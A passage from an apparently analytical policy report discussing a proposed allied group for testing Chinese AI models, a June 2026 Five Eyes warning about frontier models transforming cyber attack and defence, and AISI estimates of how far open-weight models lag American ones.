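Remler wants a larger group, in which the State Department would meet monthly with nine allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Within four months they would start work on a common way of testing Chinese models, a schedule for releasing results and a process for joint action against developers. He would close the group if it achieved nothing measurable in a year. Common tests would save work and make results comparable, but ten governments relying on the same tests would all miss whatever those tests miss,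 so it would be sensible for at least two of them to keep their own.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, a month before the Kimi K3 assessment, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The American signatories came from the NSA and CISA. The agencies told company boards and executives to install security updates faster, isolate systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported software and rehearse for a breach.

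The statement names no country or model, which probably made it easier for five governments to sign. It also leaves the reasons for the warning unclear. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, and Axios reported that both countries had closed in faster than intelligence agencies expected. GLM-5.2 had come out six days earlier. But AISI attributes that year's international warnings to the jump in ability it saw in two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

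The two explanations fit together. American models show what attackers will be able to do, and the lag of open-weight models shows roughly when they will be able to do it without anyone's permission. AISI had measured that lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months by July 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the newer figures gave defenders until some time between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jump, but GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of that range and came close to repeating it on Anthropic's tests.

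A company could have used those dates to decide which systems to fix first. The Five Eyes agencies gave only "months" as a timeframe, without stating a probability or describing the skill they expected to spread. Their warning fits well with what happened with GLM-5.3, but it was too vague to score.
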